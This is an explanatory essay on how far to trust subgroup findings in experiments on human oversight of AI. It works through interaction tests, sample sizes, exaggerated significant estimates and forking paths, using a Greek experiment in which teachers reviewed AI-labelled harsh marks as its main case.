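# How far to trust human-oversight experiments whose effects appear only in subgroups

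## What oversight experiments measure and why subgroup results are harder to establish

Human oversight of an AI system means that people review the system's outputs and have the power to correct, override or stop them. Teachers do this when they check machine-marked essays, as do radiologists when they read scans that a program has flagged. In experiments on oversight, researchers usually show people AI outputs with known errors and record how many errors they correct. In many of these experiments, a safeguard, such as a warning or an explanation, works only for some overseers, or fails only for some cases or kinds of error.

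Suppose an experiment finds that a warning makes experienced staff more alert to errors but seems to do nothing for newcomers. An organisation that uses AI could reserve the reviewing for experienced staff, give everyone the warning, or treat the difference as chance. The choice depends on how strong the evidence is that the two groups differ, and an experiment just large enough to find an overall effect usually provides only weak evidence of that.

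European law relies on human oversight to reduce the risks that remain after an AI system has met its other legal requirements. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can disregard, override or halt them. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for the others. Rigissa Megalokonomou of Monash Business School remarks in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that the promise that a human will check the AI's work is the standard reassurance when AI enters a new kind of decision.

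### The usual design

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish several ways oversight can succeed: handover, where people take control when the system fails; error detection, where they spot a bad output and decide whether to override it; and synergy, where people and system together do better than either alone. Error detection is the easiest to set up in an experiment. A participant sees a case, such as a loan application or a pupil's essay, together with an AI recommendation. The experimenters know the right answer and have made some of the recommendations wrong. They randomize some feature, such as whether the recommendation comes with an explanation, and record whether the participant corrects the error. Because assignment is random, any difference in corrections between the groups that is too large to be due to chance is an effect of that feature.

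Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used this design with teachers. Every teacher reviewed the same student work, along with a score that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The researchers independently randomized whether the score was too harsh or too lenient and whether a label attributed it to a human or an AI. The outcome, the "grading fairness gap", is how far off the score still was after the teacher revised it. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publicly recording a dated plan before they saw the data.

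Such an outcome captures part of what a deployer needs to know, because overseers also make the opposite mistake. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that people sometimes override outputs that were accurate or fair. Someone who overrides everything will catch every error but also reject every good output, so an experiment needs correct recommendations as well as wrong ones to tell vigilance from a habit of overriding. The paper also says that an effective overseer must have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce risk. An experiment gives its participants the power to change the outcome, but a reviewer at work with forty seconds per file may not have it.

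### Average effects, subgroup effects and interactions

The average effect of a safeguard is the mean difference in outcome between treated and untreated participants across the whole sample. A subgroup effect is the same difference among participants or cases that share a characteristic. An interaction is the difference between two subgroup effects. A moderator is a characteristic or condition that the size of the effect varies with.

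In a made-up example, half the overseers are experienced and half are newcomers. Without a warning, both groups correct 40% of errors. With a warning, experienced overseers correct 60% and newcomers correct 50%. The subgroup effects are 20 and 10 percentage points, and the average effect is 15. The interaction is the difference between the subgroup effects, 10 points, and experience is the moderator.

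The tutorial chapter *HTE I*, on treatment effects that vary between people, writes the same thing as a regression:

Y = β₀ + β₁W + β₂G + β₃WG

Here Y is the expected outcome, W is 1 for treated participants and 0 for the rest, and G is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The effect is β₁ among non-members and β₁ + β₃ among members, so the hypothesis that both groups respond alike is β₃ = 0. In the example, with G = 1 for experienced overseers, β₁ and β₃ are both 10. With this coding, β₁ is the effect among newcomers only, though readers of published tables often mistake it for the average effect.

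### Where a subgroup comes from

Subgroups come from randomized conditions, from types of case, or from traits of people, and a deployer can draw different conclusions from each.

Harsh and lenient scores were randomly assigned in the teacher experiment. If the AI label affects corrections more for harsh scores than for lenient ones, the direction of the error causes the difference, because random assignment made the groups alike in everything else.

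Experimenters don't assign case types at random. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from a language model, GPT-5-mini, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the model had low confidence. This help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Xu and colleagues then divided the questions by whether the model's own answer was right. People gained 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and 5.3 when it was wrong. But questions the model gets wrong may also be harder for people, or may come with less useful explanations, so the model's error may not explain the smaller gain. Comparing case types does have a statistical advantage, because differences between participants largely cancel out if everyone reviews both types.

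Experimenters cannot randomly assign traits such as experience, and these traits tend to occur together. The registry entry for another experiment on AI grading, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), lists planned exploratory comparisons by experience, subject area and prior AI use. Teachers with long experience are usually older too, and they may teach other subjects in other schools. A head teacher who only wants to choose good reviewers can still use experience as a guide if it predicts good reviewing, whatever the reason. But a head teacher who plans to train newcomers to review like veterans needs to know whether experience itself makes the difference, and randomizing the label or the explanation does not show that.

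### Significant in one group, not significant in the other

The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance by which it misses the truth through chance. Researchers conventionally call an estimate statistically significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen about one time in twenty if there were no true effect. Many subgroup claims come from running this test separately in two groups and concluding that the safeguard works for group A but not group B because the effect is significant only in A.

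A significant effect in one subgroup and a nonsignificant effect in another do not establish that the effects differ. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a counterexample in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*. One experiment yields an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant, while another yields 10 with the same standard error, which clearly is not. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. That is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, so chance could easily explain it. A 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −13 to 43, so the two effects could be equal or very far apart.

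Even a large difference between two p-values can be weak evidence that the underlying effects differ. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares a p-value of 0.005, which most researchers would consider strong evidence, with one of 0.2, which most would ignore. (The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no effect.) The corresponding estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

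This mistake appears regularly in good journals. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, read 513 articles from five leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers had reason to compare two effects. The researchers tested the interaction in 78 of these, but in the other 79 they compared significance levels at least once instead of testing the interaction. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues thought the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the faulty articles, so the claims were not all false. In the remaining two thirds, a reader could not tell whether it would have been significant.

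The experiment by Xu and colleagues lacks a direct test of whether the help worked better when the model was right than when it was wrong. The gain was 17.4 points (p = 0.006) when the model was right and 5.3 points (p = 0.213) when it was wrong, but the test set held only 122 questions, of which the model got 46 right. If the two estimates are treated as independent and roughly normal, their p-values imply standard errors of about 6.3 and 4.3 points. The 12-point difference then has a standard error of about 7.6 points and a p-value near 0.11. There may well be a real difference, but these figures do not establish it. The experiment also gives no clear evidence that people got better at catching the model's errors.

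Press accounts of the teacher experiment report results the same way. According to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, the fairness gap was 22% larger when a harsh score carried an AI label, while for lenient scores the labels made no statistically significant difference. These two results don't establish whether the label matters more for harsh scores than for lenient ones.

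### How many participants an interaction needs

Testing the interaction directly avoids the fallacy, at a price in precision. Let N people take part, half of them in each arm, and let the outcome have standard deviation s. The mean of n people has variance s²/n. The average effect is a difference between two means of N/2 people each, so its variance is 2s²/N + 2s²/N = 4s²/N, and its standard error is the square root:

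standard error of the average effect = 2s/√N

Now split the sample into two equal subgroups, each with half its members in each arm. That makes four cells of N/4 people. The interaction is the effect in one subgroup minus the effect in the other, so it involves all four cell means, each with variance 4s²/N. The variances add up to 16s²/N:

standard error of the interaction = 4s/√N

With the same participants, the interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes 4 times as many participants. An interaction as large as the average effect thus needs 4 times the sample to have the same chance of reaching significance. An interaction half as large needs its standard error cut to a quarter, which takes 16 times the sample. Gelman made this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size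 to estimate an interaction* (2018) and returned to it with further cases in a second post of the same title (2023). In each row below, the average effect is 20.

| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | the same |

Readers of the 2018 post objected that an interaction need not be half the size of the average effect. Gelman agreed that half is a default for treatments whose effect varies moderately, and that the sample-size multiple changes with the assumption. The bottom row of the table matters for oversight research because it shows the literal meaning of "it works only for some overseers". If a safeguard truly does nothing for half the overseers, an experiment large enough to detect its average effect is also large enough to detect the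 interaction.

The blog Data Colada considers a researcher who has found an effect in one group and adds a second group in which the effect vanishes. If the original experiment had 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result when the effect is real, a new experiment with cells of the same size has 51% power to detect the interaction. Restoring 80% power takes twice as many people per cell and, because there are also twice as many cells, four times the original sample. If the effect drops by 70% in the new group instead of disappearing, an original study of 100 people calls for a follow-up of 800. These figures are consistent with Gelman's calculation, which compares the interaction with the average effect over both groups rather than the effect in the original group. Adding people for whom the safeguard does nothing halves that average.

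Suppose an experiment has 1,340 participants, about as many as the teacher experiment, and measures the outcome in standard deviations, so that s = 1. The standard error is 2/√1,340, or 0.055, for the average effect and 0.109 for the interaction. For 80% power, the true value must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is the 1.96 needed to reach the threshold plus another 0.84 so that 80% of estimates exceed it. The experiment can detect an average effect of about 0.15 and an interaction of about 0.31. If the outcome is whether a participant corrects the error, and about half of them do, those figures are roughly 8 and 15 percentage points. Detecting an interaction of 0.15 would take 5,360 participants, and detecting one of 0.075 would take more than 21,000. Few oversight experiments are close to that size.

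These figures assume subgroups of equal size. Panaro, Röver and Friede (2026) give the general rule in *Empirical prior distributions for treatment-by-subgroup interaction heterogeneity in random-effects meta-analysis*. If a share p of the sample belongs to one subgroup, the standard error of the interaction is 1/√(p(1 − p)) times that of the average effect. The multiplier is 2 for an even split, 2.5 when the smaller group makes up 20% of overseers, and 3.3 when it makes up 10%. With 134 specialists among 1,340 participants, the smallest interaction the experiment can detect with 80% power rises to about 0.51 standard deviations, a very large difference to expect from a change of label or a line of warning text.

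Traits add a further difficulty because researchers often measure them with a short questionnaire. A commenter on Gelman's 2023 post called the factor of 16 too optimistic because error in measuring a moderator, such as a trait, weakens the apparent interaction, so the sample has to be even larger.

### Why significant estimates from small groups are too large

Low power also tends to make significant estimates exaggerate the true effect, which does more damage than missed discoveries. Suppose that the experiment with 1,340 participants has just enough power for its average effect of 0.15, and that the true interaction is half as large, about 0.077. The power for the interaction is then 10%. To be significant, its estimate has to exceed 1.96 times its standard error of 0.109, or about 0.21. Any significant estimate of the right sign is therefore at least 2.8 times the true value. In Gelman's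 simulation, significant estimates average more than three times the true value.

Statistically significant estimates exaggerate the true effect on average, and more so when power is lower. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved it in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, after others had shown it by simulation. They also proved that when power is below 50%, the usual 95% interval around a significant estimate contains the true value less than 95% of the time, so reporting the interval does not fix the problem. At very low power, even the sign of the estimate is unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power, in which significant estimates averaged 9.7 times the true effect and 24% of them had the wrong sign. An organisation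 that acted on an estimate with the wrong sign could assign its reviewing to the group that does it worse.

Power this low is common. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) found a median power of 13% among medical trials, which implies that a typical trial exaggerates the effect 2.9-fold when it reaches significance. Power is usually even lower for subgroups, which the 13% figure does not cover.

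The exaggeration comes from selection. If researchers reported every subgroup estimate, large or small, the estimates would be right on average. Researchers or their readers introduce the exaggeration when they pick out the estimates that cross a threshold, or just the largest of several. Correcting for the number of comparisons controls false alarms. In one example in *HTE I* with seven comparisons, the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, turns a p-value of 0.029 into 0.205. But van Zwet and Cator point out that such corrections also lower power, so the estimates that still pass are more inflated. Researchers can also correct only for the tests they know they ran, not for the forking paths, which are the other reasonable analyses they might have chosen had the data looked different. Van Zwet and Cator instead recommend shrinkage, which pulls each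 estimate towards zero, or a subgroup's estimate towards the overall average, in proportion to its noise.

Gelman's sharpest warning is about researchers who fail to find the average effect they were looking for and then turn to interactions to rescue the study. The average effect is the average of the subgroup effects, weighted by the size of each group. If a safeguard raises corrections by 20 points among half of the overseers and does nothing for the other half, the average effect is 10 points. If the average is close to zero and one half really gained 20 points, the other half must have lost about 20. A researcher who finds almost no effect overall but reports that a warning "helps only experienced reviewers" is therefore implying that it makes newcomers worse, and should give readers a reason to believe that.

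## Greek teachers and harsh AI grades: how analysis choices multiply

In their experiment on marking, Goulas and colleagues report that an AI label makes teachers worse at correcting harsh marks but has no detectable effect on how they correct lenient ones. They also report that the effect is largest among younger, better-educated and technologically confident teachers. They randomized the direction of the error, but they had to choose which teacher traits to compare and where to split teachers on each trait.

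### The experiment

The researchers invited working teachers across Greece through school mailing lists, regional school boards and professional forums, and gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. A computer assigned the 1,339 participants to four versions of the task. Every teacher saw a pupil's exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system. In the harsh versions, four answers were correct, so the suggestion was three points below the fair mark of 8. In the lenient versions, one answer was correct, so the suggestion was three points above the fair mark of 2.

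Teachers then entered their own mark from 0 to 10. A teacher who keeps the harsh 5 has a grading fairness gap of 3, and one who raises it to 7 or 9 has a gap of 1.

| Suggested mark | Mean gap, human label | Mean gap, AI label | Adjusted effect of AI label | 95% interval | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 | 0.104 to 0.496 | 677 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 | −0.627 to 0.412 | 662 |

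The adjusted effects come from regressions that control for county, subject and teacher characteristics, including how generously each teacher marked a practice exercise. For harsh marks, the plain difference in means is 0.200. Controlling for county and subject raises it to 0.264 (p = 0.022), and the full set of controls raises it to 0.300 (p = 0.003). The widely reported figure of 22% is the fully adjusted effect divided by the mean gap under the human label. Using the plain difference instead would give 14%.

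Adjustment is legitimate in a randomized experiment and mainly makes estimates more precise, but here it also increases the estimate by half. All three figures have the same sign and lie inside the interval in the table, so the choice of controls affects the size of the harsh result more than its direction. Silicon Canals, an online magazine, noticed that the article's text also differs slightly from its results table, with a harsh effect of 0.302 and a lenient one of −0.120 in the text. The discrepancies are too small to matter, but they suggest that the text and the table come from slightly different runs of the analysis.

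### Does the direction of the error matter?

The estimates in the table allow a rough test of whether the label matters more for harsh marks. The interaction is 0.300 − (−0.108), or 0.408 points. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the two standard errors are roughly 0.100 and 0.265. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.100² + 0.265²) ≈ 0.283

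The difference then has a p-value of about 0.15 and an interval from −0.15 to 0.96. The interval for lenient marks alone extends to 0.412, so the label could have as large an effect on lenient marks as on harsh ones. Goulas and colleagues write in the significance statement, a short summary for general readers, that teachers "corrected lenient mistakes equally well", but their estimate is too imprecise to establish that.

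The researchers tested the interaction directly by combining both versions in one regression, and they report that it was positive and statistically significant. They give its size and standard error only in an appendix table, so the article does not explain how a contrast of 1.4 standard errors became significant. The treatment of counties and the choice of controls could each account for some of the discrepancy.

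Goulas and colleagues cluster their standard errors by county, which allows for teachers in the same county responding alike. Suppose the AI label has a stronger effect in some counties than in others, whatever the direction of the error. The harsh and lenient estimates would then tend to be too high or too low together, and part of their error would cancel in the subtraction. With a correlation of r between the estimates, the variance of the difference is:

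0.100² + 0.265² − 2r(0.100)(0.265)

The correlation r between the two estimates would have to be about 0.7 for the interaction to be significant at the 5% level. That is high for estimates from separate groups of teachers who share only their counties. At the 10% level, a correlation of 0.35 would be enough.

Clustering probably also explains why the lenient estimate is so much less precise than the harsh one. By the formula in the previous section, a standard error of 0.265 among 662 teachers would require the gap to have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. But the lenient gap can only lie between 0 and 8 and averages about 1.9, so its standard deviation could reach 3.4 only if nearly every teacher were either exactly right or wrong by the full 8 points. Differences between counties must therefore account for much of the uncertainty. If the true standard deviation were 2, an analysis without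 clustering would put the standard error of the interaction near 0.18, and the contrast would be significant (p ≈ 0.03). Such an analysis would be defensible because the researchers assigned labels to individual teachers, not whole counties.

Shared controls could also change the result. The separate regressions estimate the effects of county, subject and teacher characteristics for each version, whereas a combined regression usually estimates one common set, which can shift both the interaction and its standard error. But the contrast is 0.32 in the raw means, 0.38 with controls for county and subject, and 0.41 with all the controls. With a standard error of 0.283, it would have to reach 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, so changing the controls is unlikely to make it significant by itself. The researchers have deposited anonymized data in a public archive, so anyone can rerun the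 combined regression with and without clustering. The reported test is evidence that direction matters, but the strength of that evidence may depend on how the analyst treats counties.

Goulas and colleagues' explanation of the contrast is weaker. They argue that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence and so let harsh AI marks stand. After entering a mark, teachers rated the grader on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. The researchers then multiplied the label's effect on perceived ability by the association between perceived ability and the fairness gap. This gave an estimated indirect effect of 0.218, or 73% of the total effect.

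But the researchers also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions, and Megalokonomou repeated this in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. If the AI label lowers perceived ability and the product is still positive, teachers who thought the grader able must have had smaller gaps, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. The argument works only if the control variables reverse the label's effect on perceived ability. The order of the questions is also a problem, as Silicon Canals points out, because a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to rate its source well.

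### Which teachers defer?

For harsh marks, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label separately in groups of teachers. The effect was 0.463 among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, and 0.533 among humanities teachers (p < 0.001 for each). It was 0.486 among teachers who rated their technological literacy highly (p < 0.05). It was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers, and those with lower technological literacy.

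In the results section, the researchers add that confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons, including the one by age, and that readers should interpret the differences "cautiously". Overlap is a rough guide, since two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the difference between the estimates is significant. The researchers also tested interactions and put the results in an appendix table.

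The significance statement is much firmer, with no caution attached to the claim that deference "was strongest among younger, highly educated, and tech-confident teachers". The conclusion describes the same teachers as "especially prone" to accepting harsh AI marks. Monash University then presented this to the public as one of the study's most striking findings, and Megalokonomou called it "counterintuitive and concerning". She did tell Dolan that the experiment took place in one country and used a single artificial task, but neither limit concerns the comparison between groups.

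An approximate check for age shows why the claim needs the caution. If the two age groups are about equal in size and their effects average to 0.300, the effect among older teachers is around 0.14. The interaction, which is the difference between the two groups' effects, is then about 0.33. Its standard error is twice that of the average effect, or 0.20, so it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. By the same arithmetic, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction between two halves of the harsh sample only if the interaction were about 0.56 or larger. That is close to the extreme case where one half has an effect of 0.60 and the other has none.

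Monash University also confuses the effect of the label with the quality of the reviewing when it says publicly that these teachers were "the least likely to challenge a harsh AI-generated grade". A large label effect means only that a group treats AI marks differently from human ones. Suppose younger teachers have an average gap of 1.15 under the human label and 1.61 under the AI label, while older teachers have gaps of 1.65 and 1.79. The label then has over three times the effect on the younger teachers, yet they still correct the AI's harsh marks better than the older teachers do. A head teacher choosing reviewers would need to compare the gaps under the AI label.

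The researchers divided the same 677 teachers by one trait at a time, so they did not estimate the effect among teachers who had all three traits: being young, highly educated and confident with technology. If younger teachers also tend to be more confident, the results for age and confidence partly repeat each other.

### How a uniform effect can look like a subgroup effect

Suppose that the AI label in fact has the same effect, 0.30, on every teacher who sees a harsh mark. The standard error in the whole harsh sample is about 0.10. If the researchers split the sample into equal halves by any trait, each half has a standard error of about 0.10 × √2, or 0.14. The true effect is then 2.14 standard errors from zero in each half, only just beyond the 1.96 needed for significance. Writing Z for a standard normal variable:

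chance of significance in one given half = P(Z > 1.96 − 2.14) ≈ 0.57

chance of significance in exactly one half = 2 × 0.57 × 0.43 ≈ 0.49

The effect would be significant in both halves about 33% of the time, in neither about 18% of the time, and in only one about 49% of the time. So even when a trait makes no difference, the most likely result is that the effect is significant in only one half.

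Goulas and colleagues examined nine traits. Besides age, education, subject and technological literacy, they looked at gender, teaching experience, study abroad, school location and how leniently the teacher marked the practice exercise. If the effect were uniform and each trait split the teachers evenly, an average of 4.4 of the nine traits would show significance in exactly one half, and the researchers highlight four. The low p-values are also less remarkable than they look, because each half has about a 13% chance of a p-value below 0.001. The 18 halves would therefore produce 2.3 of them on average, and the researchers report three.

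The real groups are less evenly split than this (69% of the teachers were women, for instance), so the match is approximate. Still, the pattern of significant and nonsignificant groups is about what one would expect if younger teachers did not respond more strongly to the label. This does not prove that the effect is uniform, and younger teachers may well respond more strongly.

### Forking paths

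Such a pattern can reach a headline without anyone having searched the data dishonestly. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes how researchers can run a single reasonable test and still get a misleading p-value. A researcher notices a pattern in the data and tests it. The forking paths are the other tests the same researcher would have run, with equally good justification, if the data had shown a different pattern.

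Gelman and Loken contrast this with fishing, where a researcher runs many tests and reports the best result. They think outright fishing is uncommon. A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, so the criticism also applies to researchers who ran only one test. Gelman and Loken regret having used the word "fishing" because it leads those researchers to conclude that they are exempt. Gelman calls the problem "multiple potential testing" in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018).

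Their example is an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics question when it is about health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, or, if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. A difference between men and women would also fit the theory, even if neither group showed a significant effect. The researcher also has to decide how to classify independents.

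Researchers face the same kinds of choices in real studies. Gelman and Loken compare two papers on women's menstrual cycles that appeared in the same psychology journal in 2013. One compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days and reported an effect on the colour of women's clothes across the whole sample. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and reported opposite effects on the politics of single and married women. Both teams could defend their choice of days, and both found a significant effect.

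The teacher experiment offers many forks of this kind:

| Choice | What Goulas and colleagues did | Other reasonable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Traits to emphasize | Age, education, subject, technological literacy | The five other traits they examined |
| Division by age | At the median, 51 | At 40, or no division, with age as a continuous variable |
| Division by technological literacy | At the median, 4 on a scale from −5 to 5 | At zero, the midpoint of the scale |
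| Outcome | Absolute distance from the fair mark | Signed distance, or whether the teacher changed the mark at all |
| Teachers who gave no age (170) | Kept in the main analysis, with an indicator for missing data | Dropped |

The teachers were divided by technological literacy at the median, which is 4 out of 5, so the less literate half includes teachers who rated themselves at 3. A reader who hears that "tech-confident" teachers defer to AI probably imagines a contrast with people who struggle with computers, but many teachers in the comparison group are fairly confident themselves.

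The researchers checked their main result with the signed gap, with out-of-range marks removed, and with the fair mark moved up or down by a point, which makes five outcomes including the original. Nine traits, two error directions, five outcomes and a choice of whether to include controls give 9 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 180 possible subgroup comparisons, before counting alternative cut-offs. Most of these overlap, so they give far fewer than 180 separate chances of a false alarm. But even nine independent traits, each tested properly with an interaction at the 5% level, would give a 37% chance of at least one false alarm.

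Several opposite findings would have been just as easy to explain. Goulas and colleagues suggest that humanities teachers defer more because their marking is more subjective. If science teachers had deferred more, the researchers could have cited one of their own participants, who wrote that AI is "fair and accurate in science subjects". If older and less confident teachers had deferred more, the obvious explanation would have been that they were unfamiliar with AI's mistakes. The researchers found a difference by age but none by teaching experience, though the two normally go together, and they could have explained a difference by experience equally well.

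Even the randomized contrast between harsh and lenient marks allowed some choice of analysis, although far less. The researchers could have reported an effect of the AI label overall, for harsh marks, for lenient marks, or a difference between the last two effects. If the label did nothing and the estimates for harsh and lenient marks were equally precise, the chance that at least one of these four tests would be significant is about 13%, not 5%. The harsh result remains significant after correcting for this by multiplying its p-value of 0.003 by four, which gives 0.012. Without the full controls, the same correction raises the p-value from 0.022 to 0.088, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

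Goulas and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the traits that made no difference. Gelman recommends going further and showing all the relevant comparisons, rather than preregistering a single one or applying a correction to the most extreme. Ideally, he would analyze them in a multilevel model, which shrinks each noisy subgroup estimate towards the others.

Strict planning can also miss real problems. A statistician who commented on Gelman's post had once noticed, while classifying tumours, that the results depended heavily on the day of the week of the biopsy. Nobody would have planned to test for that. It happened because the laboratory processed Friday's samples on Monday, after extra time in the freezer. The statistician could confirm this from the laboratory's routine, but the finding about young and confident teachers has no such independent confirmation so far.

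### What the researchers registered

A preregistration can show which forks the researchers closed in advance. The public entry for the teacher experiment is Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), in *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. They registered it six days before the planned start. It differs from the published study in several respects:

| | Public registry entry | Published article |
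|---|---|---|
| Participants | 600 | 1,339 |
| Groups | Human or AI label | Human or AI label, with a harsh or lenient mark |
| Primary outcome | Closeness to the first grader's mark | Distance from the fair mark |
| Teacher traits | None named | Nine examined |

The change of outcome is less serious than it looks. If a teacher raises the harsh 5 to 7, the new mark is two points from the suggestion and one from the fair mark of 8. For any mark between 5 and 8, the two distances add up to 3, so knowing one gives the other. Outside that range they no longer add up to 3. A mark of 10, for example, is five points from the suggestion and two from the fair mark.

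More importantly, the public entry does not mention separating harsh from lenient marks. It refers to "different hypothetical scenarios" but mentions only one comparison, between the human and AI labels. Averaged over harsh and lenient marks, the adjusted label effect in the article is about 0.10, with a standard error near 0.14 if the two estimates are independent, which is far from significant. The headline result therefore depends on separating the two.

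More participants make the estimates more precise. Each error direction has slightly more than 600 teachers, so the researchers may have planned 600 for each, which would explain the increase. But the entry gives no rule for when to stop recruiting, so a reader cannot rule out that interim results influenced the final number, although nothing suggests that they did.

The researchers may also have written a fuller plan that the public cannot see, because the entry carries a notice that some of its information is not public. The AEA RCT Registry's *FAQs* say that researchers can hide certain fields until a trial is complete, so that participants do not learn what the study is about, and can upload documents that stay private unless they authorize their release. *Trial registration*, guidance from J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized trials, says that detailed analysis plans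 can also be kept private. A hidden plan could list harsh and lenient marks, and even the nine traits. The article does not say which subgroup comparisons the researchers planned, so readers should treat them as exploratory until the researchers release a plan that lists them.

The sparse public entry complied with the AEA RCT Registry's rules. The registry's *Registration Guidelines* require researchers to state their outcomes, design and sample size, but not their subgroups or method of analysis. *In Praise of Moderation*, by the economists Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, argues that these basic fields are usually enough, but lists subgroup analysis among the cases that may call for more detail.

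Two of the researchers have since registered a more specific plan. In the AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Hedier Tajali describe an experiment with 3,000 teachers, some of whom receive an AI assistant designed to be either fair or systematically harsh. Their primary outcomes include an interaction between the pupil's name and the teacher's access to AI. If they find one, the registration will show that they planned to test for it before seeing the data.

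### What a school can conclude

The best-supported finding is that Greek teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less fully when they believed an AI had given it. The difference was probably between 0.1 and 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The teachers could work out the right answer from a checklist, so the experiment measures reluctance to overrule a source more than difficulty in spotting an error. Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could strengthen or weaken this reluctance in real marking.

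Teachers also left large errors when the suggested mark was labelled as human. They started from a mark that was three points wrong and ended, on average, 1.4 points from the fair mark in the harsh version and 1.9 in the lenient one. These errors are several times larger than any effect of the AI label. Some of this error is probably anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. But some teachers may believe that a pupil with one correct answer out of five deserves a 4, and the results cannot distinguish such standards from anchoring because no group marked the exercise without a suggestion.

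All the suggested marks were wrong, so the experiment also cannot show which teachers are good at telling right marks from wrong ones. This evidence gives a school no good reason to stop younger or more confident teachers from reviewing marks, but it does give some reason to arrange a second check of low marks, whether a colleague or a machine proposed them.

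## What preregistration fixes and what it leaves open: three recent studies

Preregistration can stop researchers from choosing a subgroup comparison after seeing the results, but only if the plan describes the comparison in detail. The public entry for the Greek experiment named no teacher traits, so it left the researchers free to compare teachers by any trait. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 had fuller plans, and their researchers say which analyses they had planned.

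### What a plan has to specify

Suppose researchers expect a warning to help experienced reviewers more than newcomers. A plan to "explore differences by experience" would leave nearly every choice open. A plan that restrains the claim would be more like this:

| Element | Example entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Years spent reviewing case files | Switching to age or job grade |
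| Measurement | One question, asked before the task | Answers influenced by the task |
| Cut-off | Five years or more | Moving the line to where the gap is widest |
| Direction | Larger effect among experienced reviewers | Explaining either result afterwards |
| Model | Linear regression with an interaction term | Choosing the scale or controls that give significance |
| Correction | Holm, across three named interactions | Leaving failed tests out of the count |
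| Power | 80% for a difference of 10 points | Reading an imprecise result as "no difference" |

When the moderator is measured matters because the experiment can change it. Reviewers who have just struggled with a task may report less confidence than they would have beforehand, so grouping them by confidence measured afterwards partly groups them by how well they did.

The statistical model matters because an interaction can exist on one scale and not on another. Suppose the warning raises corrections from 50% to 70% among experienced reviewers and from 10% to about 21% among newcomers. Experienced reviewers gain nearly twice as many percentage points, but the odds of a correction rise by a factor of about 2.3 in both groups. A logistic regression, which compares odds, would therefore show no interaction.

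### When a registered interaction fails

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) surveyed 1,919 US job seekers using a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features the researchers randomize independently. Each participant chose eight times between two AI hiring systems. The systems differed in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, human evaluation from the start (the "opt-out") or an independent bias audit. The experiment measures how much job seekers want human oversight and doesn't test how well that oversight works.

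Involving a human in the decision raised the probability that a participant chose a system by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that the appeal and the opt-out would have larger effects when a human was already involved. For the opt-out, the difference was almost exactly zero (p = 0.99), with a 90% interval from −1.8 to 1.8 points. For the appeal, it was 2.5 points (p = 0.021), but their check using logistic regression gave p = 0.31.

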